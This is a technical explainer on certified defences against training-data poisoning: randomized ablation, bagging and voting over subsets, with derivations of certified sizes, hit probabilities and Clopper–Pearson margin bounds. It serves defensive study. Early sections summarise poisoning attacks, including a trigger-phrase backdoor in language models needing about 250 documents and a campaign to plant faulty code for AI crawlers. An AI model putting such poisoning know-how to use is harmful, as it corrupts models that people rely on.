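# Randomized ablation against data poisoning: how its probabilistic guarantees work and how they differ from deterministic ones

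## Poisoned training data, voting models and what a certificate states

Randomized ablation protects a machine-learning classifier against data poisoning, an attack in which someone inserts, deletes or modifies training examples to change the trained model's predictions. The defender trains many models, each on a small random subset of the training data, and has them vote on each new input. A few poisoned examples can affect only some of the models, so if the vote is lopsided enough, the defender can prove that no change to a certain number of training examples would alter the result. Voting over random or fixed subsets is now the most common provable defence against poisoning, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

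### How an attacker poisons a training set

Spam filters make a good example, because they learn from mail that strangers send. SpamBayes, an open-source filter, scores every word by how often it has turned up in spam and in legitimate mail, and combines the scores of the words in a new message into a verdict. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked it with spam that contained a whole dictionary of ordinary English. Once the filter had trained on those messages, everyday words carried the scores of spam words, and legitimate mail began to disappear from the inbox. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 such messages were enough to make the filter useless to most people. (They were very long messages, to be fair. At 204 of them, the attack supplied six to seven times as many words as all the real mail together.)

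The same researchers also tested an attack on a single message. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go unread can send the victim spam that mentions the rival's company, products and staff. Sending 300 attack messages changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message. The attack may go unnoticed because it need not affect the victim's other mail.

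Both attacks insert examples, which requires no access to anything the defender holds. Modification means changing the content or label of an existing example. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported masses of spam to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Deletion is the attacker's weakest option because it only shrinks the clean data.

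The number of examples an attacker needs to poison a language model seems to depend very little on the size of the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a public campaign to poison training data, which asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it.

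It makes more sense to count poisoned examples than to quote percentages, and certificates use counts. Let r be the number of training examples that the attacker changes. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, count a modified example once. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, treat a modification as a removal followed by an insertion, so it counts as two changes. A guarantee against ten changes under Levine and Feizi's count therefore covers ten insertions but only five modifications, and readers have to convert the figures before comparing the two papers.

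### A guarantee for one input

Many defences try to find poisoned examples and remove them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) surveys many of these defences and the attacks that evade them, for instance by placing poisoned inputs close to one another so that none is an outlier. Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't show whether it will stop new ones.

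A certificate is a proof, for one test input, that poisoning at most r examples cannot change the prediction. If h(D, x) is the prediction on input x after training on the dataset D, the certificate proves that h(D′, x) = h(D, x) for every dataset D′ that an attacker can produce from D with at most r changes, including through attacks that haven't been invented yet.

The guarantee also applies when D is already poisoned, which is useful because a defender seldom knows whether the data are clean. If the attacker made at most r changes, the clean original is one of the datasets D′, so the prediction is the same as it would have been with clean data.

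Some earlier work used the word "certified" for a different kind of guarantee. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) computed an approximate upper limit on the average test loss of a defender who removes outliers and fits a model to the remaining data. The attacker can add points but cannot change or remove existing ones. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with an idealised outlier filter that knows the true centre of each class, the limit on the error rate was 7% even with 30% poison added. Film reviews were far easier to attack, and 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The limit assumes that the average loss on clean training data is close to the average loss on new data, and that removing outliers does little damage to the clean data.

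The contractor's attack shows why the difference matters. One lost bid barely changes an average, so a filter could stay within a 7% limit and still lose the message the attacker was targeting. A certificate for that message would rule out the loss, with no assumption about the distribution that the message or the training data came from. But a certificate covers only the input it was computed for, so any claim about future mail still requires an assumption about the distribution.

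### Why a vote resists poison

Suppose five models each learn from two messages drawn at random from a training set of ten. A real filter would train on far more messages, but small numbers keep the arithmetic short. The draws are messages 1 and 4, 2 and 9, 3 and 7, 7 and 10, and 5 and 6. Now an attacker tampers with message 7.

The first, second and fifth models are not trained on message 7, so their training data are unchanged. If the training procedure is fixed, their predictions are unchanged too. The third and fourth models may now predict anything. If all five models classified a new email as legitimate before the attack, at least three still do, and the result of the vote stays the same. But if the first model's prediction had differed from the other four, the vote before the attack would have been 4 to 1, and the attacker could change it to 2 to 3.

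This argument depends only on how many models the bad example can reach and on the original margin of the vote, regardless of what the attacker wrote in message 7 or how the models learn. The subsets therefore have to be small, so that one bad example reaches few models. Voting over random subsets is an old technique for improving accuracy, and Levine and Feizi note that the statistician Peter Bühlmann recommended subsets of half the data for that purpose. With subsets that large, one bad example would reach about half of the models.

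### The ideal vote and the finite ensemble

The toy vote depended on luck. Message 7 landed in two of the five subsets, but on another draw it might have landed in none, or, with a chance of about 6%, in three or more, which would have given the attacker control of a majority. Theorists avoid this dependence on luck by analysing a different vote.

Each model in the ensemble is called a base classifier. The ideal vote is the class that a base classifier is most likely to predict after training on a freshly drawn subset. It equals the vote of infinitely many models, and the literature calls it the smoothed classifier. p_j denotes the probability that such a base classifier predicts class j for the input in question, over both the random draw of the subset and any randomness in training, such as random initial weights. The vote margin is the probability of the top class minus that of the runner-up.

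With ten messages and subsets of two, there are only 45 possible pairs, so the ideal vote can be worked out in full. Each message belongs to nine pairs, so tampering with one message can affect at most a fifth of the vote. Suppose 36 of the 45 possible models call the email legitimate and 9 call it spam. The worst attack on a single message leaves 27 against 18, so the ideal vote still calls the email legitimate. The attack did overturn the five-model vote, which had also split four to one.

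This sum is too large to compute for real training sets. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training examples, and Jia and colleagues by default drew 30 of them, with replacement, for each model. There are about 2 × 10^143 possible draws, and they trained 1,000 models. The finite ensemble consists of the N base classifiers that are actually trained.

The proof in randomized ablation applies to the ideal vote, but the defender has only the finite ensemble. The share of the N models that predict class j is an estimate of p_j, and a good one when N is large. But the estimated margin may be larger than the true one, and in a close case the ensemble may favour a different class from the ideal vote. The guarantee is probabilistic only because of this estimation error.

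### From blanked pixels to left-out examples

Levine and Feizi (2019) introduced randomized ablation in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* to protect image classifiers against an attacker who alters a few pixels of a picture at test time, rather than one who tampers with training data. They kept a small random selection of pixels, blanked the rest (the "ablation"), had a neural network classify what remained, and repeated this 10,000 times per picture.

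An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and randomized ablation in its best setting kept 45 and blanked the rest. An attacker who changes eight pixels will miss all 45 more often than not, so most of the blanked copies look the same before and after the attack. For over half of the test digits, the method could certify the correct answer against any change to eight pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figure was 16. A concurrent method that replaced pixels with random values certified four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet. Blanking does better because the network can distinguish a missing pixel from a real one. Keeping more pixels improves accuracy but reduces robustness. On MNIST, keeping 100 pixels instead of 45 raised accuracy from 96.7% to 98.75% and lowered the median guarantee from eight pixels to four.

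That paper already warned that the bound holds for "the true population value", which is the ideal vote, but not necessarily for an estimate of it. It used a separate sampling procedure to find out which class wins the ideal vote.

In 2020, two groups adapted randomized ablation to poisoning at about the same time. The training set replaces the image, and a training example replaces a pixel. The defender now protects the whole process of training on a dataset and then classifying one input. Jia and colleagues drew their subsets with replacement, which is called bagging, and proved a guarantee for it. Others had already proposed bagging as a defence against poisoning, but without a proof. Drawing without replacement, called subagging, is the exact counterpart of blanking pixels. Levine and Feizi worked out that version in an appendix to *Deep Partition Aggregation*, but built their own defence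 on fixed, disjoint subsets, so they didn't need to estimate vote shares from random samples.

Each vote takes much more compute when randomized ablation is applied to training data instead of pixels. In the pixel setting, a vote takes one pass through an existing network, so 10,000 votes per picture are feasible. In the poisoning setting, each vote requires training a new model, though the defender can reuse the same models for every test input.

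### Certified size and certified accuracy

The certified size of a test input is the largest r for which its certificate holds. It grows with the vote margin and also depends on the number of training examples n and the subset size s. An email on which nearly all models agree therefore has a larger certified size than one with a close vote.

The proof does not establish whether an attack larger than the certified size will succeed. In practice, the vote often withstands larger attacks. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which applies voting over disjoint subsets to language models, describes its certificates as conservative and tests an actual attack on 10% of the data used to tune a one-billion-parameter model. At the lower of two sampling temperatures, the attack succeeded 9% to 36% of the time against a single model, depending on the topic,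 and less than 2% of the time against a vote of twenty models.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same, but the prediction may be wrong. A filter that ignores its training data and marks every message as spam has an unlimited certified size. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and whose certified size is at least r. If five test emails have certified sizes of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 9, and the vote misclassifies only the last one, certified accuracy at r = 4 is 40%. Only the emails with sizes 4 and 6 count, because the one with size 9 is misclassified and the other two have sizes below 4.

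On MNIST, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% at r = 100, using 1,000 models with 100 training examples each. Apart from a small chance that the estimated margins were wrong, this means that the ideal vote classifies at least 91.1% of the test digits correctly whatever an attacker does to any 100 training examples. The figure is conservative in one respect because, as Levine and Feizi point out, certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could poison a different set of examples for each test input, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

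## Choosing random subsets and deriving how much poisoning a vote survives

A certificate for a vote over random subsets compares the vote margin with the hit probability, which is the chance that a random subset contains at least one example the attacker has changed. The derivation is easiest when the defender knows the ideal vote exactly. Estimating that vote from a finite ensemble adds a statistical step but doesn't change the argument.

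### How likely a subset is to contain a changed example

Suppose the attacker modifies r of the n training examples, and the defender draws subsets of s different examples. There are C(n, s) ways to choose s items out of n, all equally likely, and C(n − r, s) of them avoid every modified example. The hit probability is therefore

q = 1 − C(n − r, s) / C(n, s).

In the earlier case of ten messages drawn in pairs, one modified message gives q = 9/45, or 0.2. Two modified messages give 17/45, or about 0.38, which is slightly less than double because one pair contains both.

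Drawing with replacement gives a simpler formula. Each draw misses the modified examples with probability 1 − r/n, and the draws are independent, so q = 1 − (1 − r/n)^s.

For a training set of MNIST's size (n = 60,000), with s = 100 and r = 100, each draw has a 599 in 600 chance of missing the modified examples. All hundred draws miss with a probability of about 0.846, so q is 0.1536. Sampling without replacement raises q slightly, to 0.1538, because no example is drawn twice. An attacker who modifies 0.17% of the training set therefore reaches about 15% of the models.

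When r and s are both small compared with n, q is close to 1 − e^(−rs/n), so it depends almost entirely on the product rs. For 200 altered labels and subsets of 50, where rs is again 10,000, Levine and Feizi also get 0.154. Halving the subset size roughly doubles the number of changes an attacker needs to reach the same share of models.

### Why the margin must exceed twice the hit probability

In the ten-message example, the worst attack on one message turned a vote of 36 to 9 into 27 to 18. It affected only nine models but cut the lead by 18, because each switched vote subtracts one from the winner's total and adds one to its rival's.

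Levine and Feizi gave a short general proof for pixels that also works for training examples. Imagine that the defender draws positions in the training list, so that the same draw makes sense before and after the attack. The probability p_j that a model predicts class j then splits in two:

p_j = P(predicts j, subset misses the changes) + P(predicts j, subset contains a change).

The attack cannot alter the term for subsets that miss the changes, because those subsets hold exactly the same data as before. The other term lies somewhere between 0 and q, both before and after the attack. No class can therefore gain or lose more than q. The top class keeps at least p_top − q, every other class ends with at most its old share plus q, and the prediction survives whenever

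p_top − p_runner-up > 2q.

With n = 60,000, s = 100 and r = 100, the margin has to exceed 0.307. If 60% of the ideal vote goes to the right digit and 25% to the runner-up, the margin is 0.35 and the prediction is safe against any modification of 100 training examples. If the split is 55% to 30%, the margin is only 0.25 and the prediction has no certificate for an attack of that size.

The pixel experiments used a cruder test, p_top − q > 1/2, which works because a class with more than half the vote wins however the others divide the rest. This test agrees with the margin test when there are two classes, but with ten it can certify far fewer modified examples. If the top class has 60% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the margin test allows q to approach 0.25, or 172 modified examples in the MNIST-sized case, while the cruder test stops at 0.10, or 63 examples. The cruder test has the advantage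 of requiring an estimate of only one probability.

### Modifying, deleting and inserting examples

The argument so far assumes that the training set keeps its size. Jia and colleagues proved a theorem for sampling with replacement that also covers attacks that delete or insert examples. Let n′ be the number of examples after the attack. The prediction is safe if the margin exceeds

(n′/n)^s − 2((max(n, n′) − r)/n)^s + 1

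for every n′ between n − r and n + r. (They also subtract two minute rounding terms from the margin.) Fixing n′ gives a separate requirement for each pure form of attack. The numbers in the table are for n = 60,000 and s = 100.

| Attack | The margin must exceed | Required margin at r = 100 | Certified size at a margin of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification only | 2(1 − (1 − r/n)^s) | 0.307 | 357 |
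| Deletion only | 1 − (1 − r/n)^s | 0.154 | 1,365 |
| Insertion only | (1 + r/n)^s − 1 | 0.181 | 386 |

In the ten-message example, the vote survives three deletions, two insertions or one modification, because each kind of change affects the vote differently. Deleting messages removes models from the ideal vote. In the worst case, all of those models had voted for "legitimate", but the rival gains no votes. After three deletions, 24 of the 45 pairs are gone and "legitimate" still leads 12 to 9. A fourth deletion could leave it behind, 6 to 9. Inserting messages keeps every old pair but adds new ones that may all vote for the rival. Two new messages create 21 new pairs, for a worst case of 36 to 30, and a third makes it 36 to 42. Modifying two messages can change the vote to 19 against 26.

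The insertion formula differs because the original votes become a smaller share of a larger total. With 100 insertions, the number of possible draws grows by a factor of 1.181. The original margin is therefore divided by 1.181, and the result must exceed the 15.3% of draws that now contain an inserted example. Multiplying both by 1.181 gives the requirement of 0.181 in the table.

When the vote is nearly unanimous, insertion is almost as damaging as modification, because either way the attacker has to control about half of all possible draws. Deletion, by contrast, can't overturn a unanimous vote unless it removes the whole training set, because every remaining draw already voted for the winner.

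Real attacks can mix modifications, insertions and deletions. Jia and colleagues count a deletion paired with an insertion as one modification, so an attacker who deletes 60 examples and inserts 100 has made 100 changes. The general theorem covers such mixtures, but a defender can use the modification formula for all of them. In the MNIST-sized example, keeping the training set at its original size is the attacker's best option for every r up to 418, which includes every r that can be certified, since even a unanimous vote has no certificate beyond 414. The first limit is above the second for any n and s. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the curve for modifications coincided with the curve for all attacks combined.

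The separate formulas still help a defender who can rule out some kinds of attack. For example, if an attacker can't change or delete an email provider's stored messages, the provider only needs to consider insertions, and can certify against 100 of them with a margin of 0.181 instead of 0.307.

### The worst possible learner

Jia and colleagues started from a lemma about statistical tests, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, instead of using the short proof. A test here is a rule for deciding which of two distributions produced an observation. The lemma shows that the best test for a given error rate ranks the possible observations by how much more probable they are under the first distribution than under the second. It then attributes observations to the first distribution, starting from the top of the ranking, until it reaches that error rate.

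In the poisoning problem, the observation is a random subset of either the clean training set or the poisoned one. The test is to train a model on the subset and check whether it predicts the top class for the input. The defender knows how often models trained on clean subsets predict that class, and needs to know how rarely models trained on poisoned subsets could predict it.

Subsets containing an original example that the attacker removes or overwrites can occur only before the attack, and subsets containing one of the attacker's examples can occur only afterwards. Subsets made up entirely of untouched examples can occur in both cases. By the lemma, the defender's worst case is that the top class gets as many of its votes as possible from subsets that can no longer occur after the attack. The runner-up, meanwhile, gets all its existing votes from untouched subsets and also wins every subset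 that contains one of the attacker's examples. In a modification attack, the top class then falls to p_top − q and the runner-up rises by q, so the required margin is again 2q.

For plain subsampling, the lemma gives the same bound as a few lines of elementary probability. It also identifies the arrangement of votes that is worst for the top class, which Jia and colleagues used to prove that their result is tight. Their proof, which sets the rounding terms to zero, constructs a training algorithm and a poisoned dataset with r changes, for any r above the certified size. The algorithm produces the given vote shares on the clean data, but the top class loses or ties on the poisoned data. Nobody can therefore certify a larger size from the two vote shares alone without assuming something about how the models learn.

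The algorithm in that proof is contrived. Every model trained on an original example that the attack removes votes for the top class, as far as that class's vote share allows, and every model trained on one of the attacker's examples votes for the runner-up. A neural network trained on a hundred digits, one of them mislabelled, would often classify a new digit as it would have if all the labels were correct. This helps to explain why votes often withstand attacks larger than the certified size. Tightness means only that a better certificate would need more information about the learning algorithm or about how the votes are spread across the subsets.

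In October 2026, Rose and Oprea's *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* derived the same requirement by a more general method. It recovers the bagging certificate exactly for attacks that replace examples, whether the subsets are drawn with or without replacement. The proof of exactness also requires that the training examples all differ from one another and that the attacker's replacements do too. If messages 3 and 7 are identical, a model trained on messages 3 and 5 receives the same data as a model trained on messages 7 and 5. No algorithm can treat those two subsets differently, so the worst arrangement of votes may be impossible. With duplicates in the data, the 2q requirement is therefore still valid but may be stricter than necessary.

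### Three ways of drawing a subset

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked which other sampling schemes support a certificate. They showed that a scheme has one if the attack changes the probability of drawing each subset containing only untouched examples by no more than a known factor. The proof resembles the elementary one above. They compared drawing without replacement, drawing with replacement, and "binomial selection", which includes each example independently with probability s/n, so s is only the average subset size.

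In binomial selection, a subset misses all r modified examples with probability (1 − s/n)^r, so q = 1 − (1 − s/n)^r. This is the with-replacement formula with r and s swapped. The two schemes have the same hit probability exactly when r = s, and binomial selection has the lower one when r is larger than s. Its advantage comes from variation in subset size, since unusually small subsets are more likely to miss the poison.

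The differences are tiny unless the subsets are very small and the attack is very large. For the 13,007 MNIST training images of 1s and 7s, with s = 10 and r = 850, the hit probability is 0.480 for binomial selection and 0.491 for the other two schemes. Chen and colleagues trained 1,000 models per scheme on this task. Certified accuracy dropped to zero at r = 868 for binomial selection, 857 with replacement and 855 without. Binomial selection rarely produced subsets too small to learn from. More than 994 of the 1,000 subsets contained more than three examples, and the models trained on those were over 80% accurate. On the full MNIST set and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the three schemes performed almost identically, so a defender can reasonably choose whichever is most convenient.

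Chen and colleagues also correctly describe their certificate for drawing with replacement as tighter than that of Jia and colleagues, but the improvement has no practical value. Jia and colleagues' proof requires certain probabilities to be whole multiples of 1/n^s, the probability of a single draw, so they round the two vote shares and subtract the rounding difference from the margin. Chen and colleagues' proof requires no rounding. Each correction is smaller than 1/n^s, which is less than 10^−477 for n = 60,000 and s = 100, so it could change a certified size only if the margin matched the threshold to more than 400 decimal places.

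That paper's general formula for drawing without replacement has one ratio upside down. The error doesn't matter when the training set keeps its size, or for mixed attacks, because their worst case is modification. For attacks that only insert examples, it makes the required margin too small. With n = 60,000, s = 100 and r = 100, the printed formula gives a required margin of 0.130, but the correct value, C(n + r, s)/C(n, s) − 1, is 0.181.

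### How large the subsets should be

Models trained on larger subsets are more accurate and tend to agree on the right answer, which widens the margin. But larger subsets also raise the hit probability, which increases the margin the certificate requires.

Even a unanimous vote has a margin of only 1, so the hit probability must stay below one half, however good the models are. This limits the certified size to roughly 0.69 n/s. For n = 60,000, the limit is 1,370 modified examples with subsets of 30, 414 with subsets of 100 and 41 with subsets of 1,000. Subsets of half the training set, drawn without replacement, give no certificate against even one modified example.

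The ceiling depends on the ratio n/s, not n alone. To certify a vote of classifiers against 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a defender would have to train each model on less than about 1/360 of the data, even if the vote were unanimous. That may still be plenty to learn from in a large collection of text, but with a few thousand labelled examples, each model would get only around ten.

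Below the ceiling, the effect of shrinking the subsets depends on how quickly the models get worse. The certified size is approximately (n/s) × −ln(1 − margin/2), so halving the subset size s doubles it if the margin stays the same. If the margin for some input is 0.8, halving s increases the certified size as long as the new margin is above about 0.45.

Levine and Feizi's results show that either outcome is possible. Their fixed, disjoint subsets involve the same trade-off as random ones. The median certified size in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

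| Dataset | Average examples per model | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On MNIST, models that were wrong half the time gave a larger median certified size than models that were right three times out of four. The less accurate models' errors were scattered over many digits, so the correct digit still had a large lead. On CIFAR-10, cutting the subsets from 1,000 photographs to 200 reduced the median certified size from nine to five, because the margins shrank too much for the lower hit probability to compensate. With 50 photographs per model, the vote was wrong on more than half of the test images, so there was no median to report.

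Jia and colleagues saw the same pattern with random subsets. Raising s improved accuracy on unpoisoned data but made certified accuracy fall faster as r grew. The best subset size therefore depends on the attack the defender wants to withstand. A defender mainly concerned about five poisoned examples should use larger subsets than one concerned about five hundred. Jia and colleagues used subsets of 30 examples for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10 by default, while Rose and Oprea used 30 to 300 for MNIST and 200 to 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

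Small subsets have a further drawback when there are many classes. A random subset of 30 MNIST digits lacks any particular digit about 4% of the time, and a model trained without that digit cannot be expected to recognise it. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on small, unbalanced subsets tended to predict whichever class was most common in their own subset. That class varies between subsets, so the votes are spread across classes and the margins shrink. They corrected for this by weighting the classes equally during training, which doesn't invalidate the certificate because the proof holds for any training procedure.

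A better way to make small subsets work is to use a pretrained network. Jia and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet to turn the CIFAR-10 photographs into more informative features, then trained their base classifiers on those features. This considerably improved certified accuracy with subsets of only 100 images. The certificate covers poisoning of the CIFAR-10 training data but not of ImageNet or the pretrained network, which the defender has to trust.

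Chen and colleagues tried something similar with training examples the defender knows are clean. Every model trains on all the clean examples plus a random draw from the rest, so n and s in the formulas count only examples that an attacker could have poisoned. In all of their experiments, certified accuracy rose with the number of clean examples, and it rose most when the subsets were small.

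## Estimating the vote margin from the models actually trained

The formulas for the certified size use the vote shares of the ideal vote, but a defender who has trained N models knows only how those N voted. The defender therefore uses a lower bound on the top class's share and an upper bound on the share of every other class. If the bounds hold, the true margin is at least as large as the estimated one, so the certified size is no larger than the true shares would give. The defender also chooses the failure probability, alpha, which limits the chance that the random draw of subsets makes a bound wrong.

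### The certification algorithm

Jia and colleagues certify a whole list of test inputs with one set of models:

1. Fix alpha, the subset size s, the number of models N and the list of test inputs.
2. Draw N random subsets of the training set, each independently of the others.
3. Train one base classifier on each subset.
4. For each test input, count the votes. Let N_j be the number of models that predict class j.
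5. Compute a lower bound on the share of the class with the most votes, and an upper bound on the share of each other class. The largest of these upper bounds applies to the runner-up, unless 1 minus the top class's lower bound is smaller, in which case use that.
6. Subtract the runner-up's upper bound from the top class's lower bound. If the result is not positive, abstain, which means giving neither a prediction nor a certificate for that input.
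7. Otherwise, report the top class and the largest r for which the estimated margin exceeds the required one.

Step 7 can use the modification formula, which also covers mixed attacks and can be solved directly. The certified size is the largest whole number below n(1 − (1 − margin/2)^(1/s)). Jia and colleagues instead use binary search to find r in their general theorem, checking at most two sizes of the poisoned training set for each r.

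### Bounding a vote share from a count

Once the training set and the test input are fixed, each model predicts class j with probability p_j. The predictions are independent because the defender drew the subsets independently, so the count N_j follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability p_j. This holds for any learning algorithm and any data, poisoned or not.

The guarantee depends on the defender following the sampling scheme. For example, a defender who discards unbalanced subsets and draws again is no longer choosing uniformly among all subsets, so the hit probability in the certificate no longer gives the chance that a sampled subset contains poisoned data.

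C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard bounds for a binomial probability in 1934. Their lower bound is the value of p_j at which a count of N_j or higher would occur with probability alpha. Suppose 700 of 1,000 models classify an email as legitimate, and alpha is 0.001. The lower bound is then 0.653, because if that were the true share, a count of 700 or more would have a probability of about 0.001, and for any smaller share it would be less likely. The lower bound can exceed the true share only when the count is unusually high, which happens with probability at most alpha whatever the true share is. The upper bound works the same way for unusually low counts.

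In practice, software computes both bounds as quantiles of the Beta distribution. With Beta(q; a, b) for the q-quantile of the distribution with shape parameters a and b, they are

lower bound = Beta(alpha; N_j, N − N_j + 1)

upper bound = Beta(1 − alpha; N_j + 1, N − N_j).

The formula above corrects an error in Jia and colleagues' paper on bagging, which prints the upper bound with the lower bound's shape parameters. The error makes the upper bound too small, by about 0.001 when N is 1,000, and leaves it undefined for a class with no votes.

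With only two classes, the spam share is 1 minus the legitimate share, so one bound is enough. In the example, the observed margin is 0.4, but the defender can rely only on a margin of 0.653 − 0.347, or about 0.307. For n = 60,000 and s = 100, this uncertainty about the vote reduces the certified size by about a quarter, from 133 modifications to 99, even with 1,000 models trained.

### Dividing alpha over the classes

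In a task with ten classes, a certificate relies on ten bounds, any of which could be wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. So if each of c bounds fails with probability at most alpha/c, the chance that any of them fails is at most alpha. This holds even if the failures aren't independent, which is essential here because every vote for one class is a vote lost to the others.

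Jia and colleagues took this method from their earlier work on protecting image classifiers against altered test images. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) compared it with a simpler option, which uses all of alpha for the top class's lower bound and assumes that the runner-up has all the remaining probability. They also considered two established methods for bounding many proportions at once and rejected both. One requires an expected count of at least five for every class, but many of ImageNet's thousand classes get almost no votes. The other achieves its confidence level only approximately and may fall slightly short.

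The choice matters most when votes are spread over several classes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 models choose the right digit, 250 choose the runner-up and the other 150 are scattered. If these shares were exact, the certified size would be 115 modifications. The simpler option gives a lower bound of 0.551 for the top class and therefore an upper bound of 0.449 for the runner-up, which reduces the certified size to 31. Splitting alpha over ten classes gives a slightly worse lower bound for the top class, 0.541, but a much tighter upper bound for the runner-up, 0.304, and the certified size is 75. The simpler option is better only when nearly all the models agree, and then only slightly. For a unanimous vote, it gives a lower bound of 0.993, compared with 0.991 when alpha is split.

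Chen and colleagues divide alpha by two instead of ten because they compute bounds only for the two classes with the most votes. In the same example, this raises the certified size from 75 to 80. If the ensemble has the right winner, the lower-placed classes can safely be ignored when bounding the runner-up. The true runner-up can't have more votes than the class in second place, so its upper bound can't be higher either.

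The top class needs more care because the defender picks it by looking at the votes, and its lead may be partly luck. If two classes are almost level in the ideal vote, either could get an unusually high count and earn a false certificate, so the real chance of failure can approach twice alpha. The certificate for 99 modifications in the spam example is therefore valid only if the defender decided to test "legitimate" before seeing the votes. Dividing alpha by two covers both possible winners and reduces the certified size to 97. In tasks with more classes, dividing alpha by the number of classes covers every possible winner. Chen and colleagues divide alpha by two, so when there are more than two classes, the union bound does not cover the choice of top class.

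*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) solved the same problem with a second sample. Its method protects a classifier against small changes to a test image by adding random noise to many copies of the image and taking a vote. It used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and a fresh 100,000 to bound that class's share of the vote. In the poisoning setting, each vote requires training a model, so giving up two modifications out of 99 is better than drawing a fresh sample.

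### Reusing the same models for many inputs

Jia and colleagues use the same 1,000 models to classify all 10,000 images in MNIST's standard test set, so the votes on different images are not independent. For example, if the training subsets happen to include too few clear examples of the digit 8, this can distort the vote counts for hundreds of test images at once.

The union bound still applies because it doesn't need independence. With e test inputs, each input gets a failure probability of alpha/e, and with c classes, each bound gets alpha/(e × c). For alpha = 0.001, 10,000 test digits and ten classes, each bound's failure probability is one in a hundred million. The chance that any of the 10,000 certificates is wrong is then at most 0.001.

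This division weakens the guarantees surprisingly little for how severe it looks. The lower bound for a unanimous vote of 1,000 models drops from 0.991 to 0.982. The effect is larger for the vote of 600 to 250, whose certified size falls from 75 to 56, because bounds on a divided vote are wider to begin with.

The same method is still used for other kinds of randomized predictions. For example, *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) relies on 3M Clopper–Pearson bounds at once and allows each one 1/(3M) of the total failure probability.

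The defender has to choose e in advance, which is easy for a test set but awkward for a spam filter, because the number of emails it will classify isn't fixed. The defender can instead plan for a generous number. With a million emails and two classes, each bound is allowed a failure probability of 5 × 10^−10, and the lower bound for a unanimous vote of 1,000 models is still 0.979.

### How many models, and how small an alpha

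If a share p of the ideal vote goes to the top class, all N models choose it with probability p^N. Setting this equal to alpha gives a lower bound on p of alpha^(1/N) when the vote is unanimous, as Cohen and colleagues noted. The defender can't establish a higher bound from N votes, even if every possible model would agree.

The table shows how this affects certificates against modification in a two-class task with n = 60,000, s = 100 and alpha = 0.001. The defender chose the class in advance and is certifying one input.

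| Models trained | Lower bound, unanimous vote | Certified size | Lower bound, 70% of votes | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.708 | 139 | 0.337 | abstains |
| 100 | 0.933 | 339 | 0.543 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 406 | 0.653 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 413 | 0.686 | 123 |
| Exact shares known | 1 | 414 | 0.7 | 133 |

For a unanimous vote, the gap between the bound and the true share is proportional to 1/N, so a hundred models are enough to get most of the possible certificate. For a divided vote, the gap is proportional to 1/√N, so ten times as many models reduce it by a factor of only a little over three. A large ensemble therefore helps most on inputs where the models disagree.

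Alpha has much less influence, because the width of the bounds depends on its logarithm. With 1,000 unanimous models, lowering alpha from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the bound from 0.993 to 0.986 and the certified size from 406 to 398. With 700 votes out of 1,000, the same change reduces the certified size from 99 to 82, a noticeable loss but a modest one given that the failure probability is a thousand times smaller.

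When the vote is unanimous, the formula alpha^(1/N) implies that squaring alpha has the same effect as halving the number of models. A defender who wants an error probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand can therefore keep the same bound by training twice as many models. Because alpha is divided by 100,000 for MNIST's test set, 1,000 models are only as good as 375 would be for a single bound at the full alpha.

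In experiments, Jia and colleagues found that certified accuracy was relatively insensitive to alpha, and Cohen and colleagues found the same with noisy images. Accepting a higher alpha gains little. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 would add nine modifications to the 99 in the table, while training ten times as many models would add 24.

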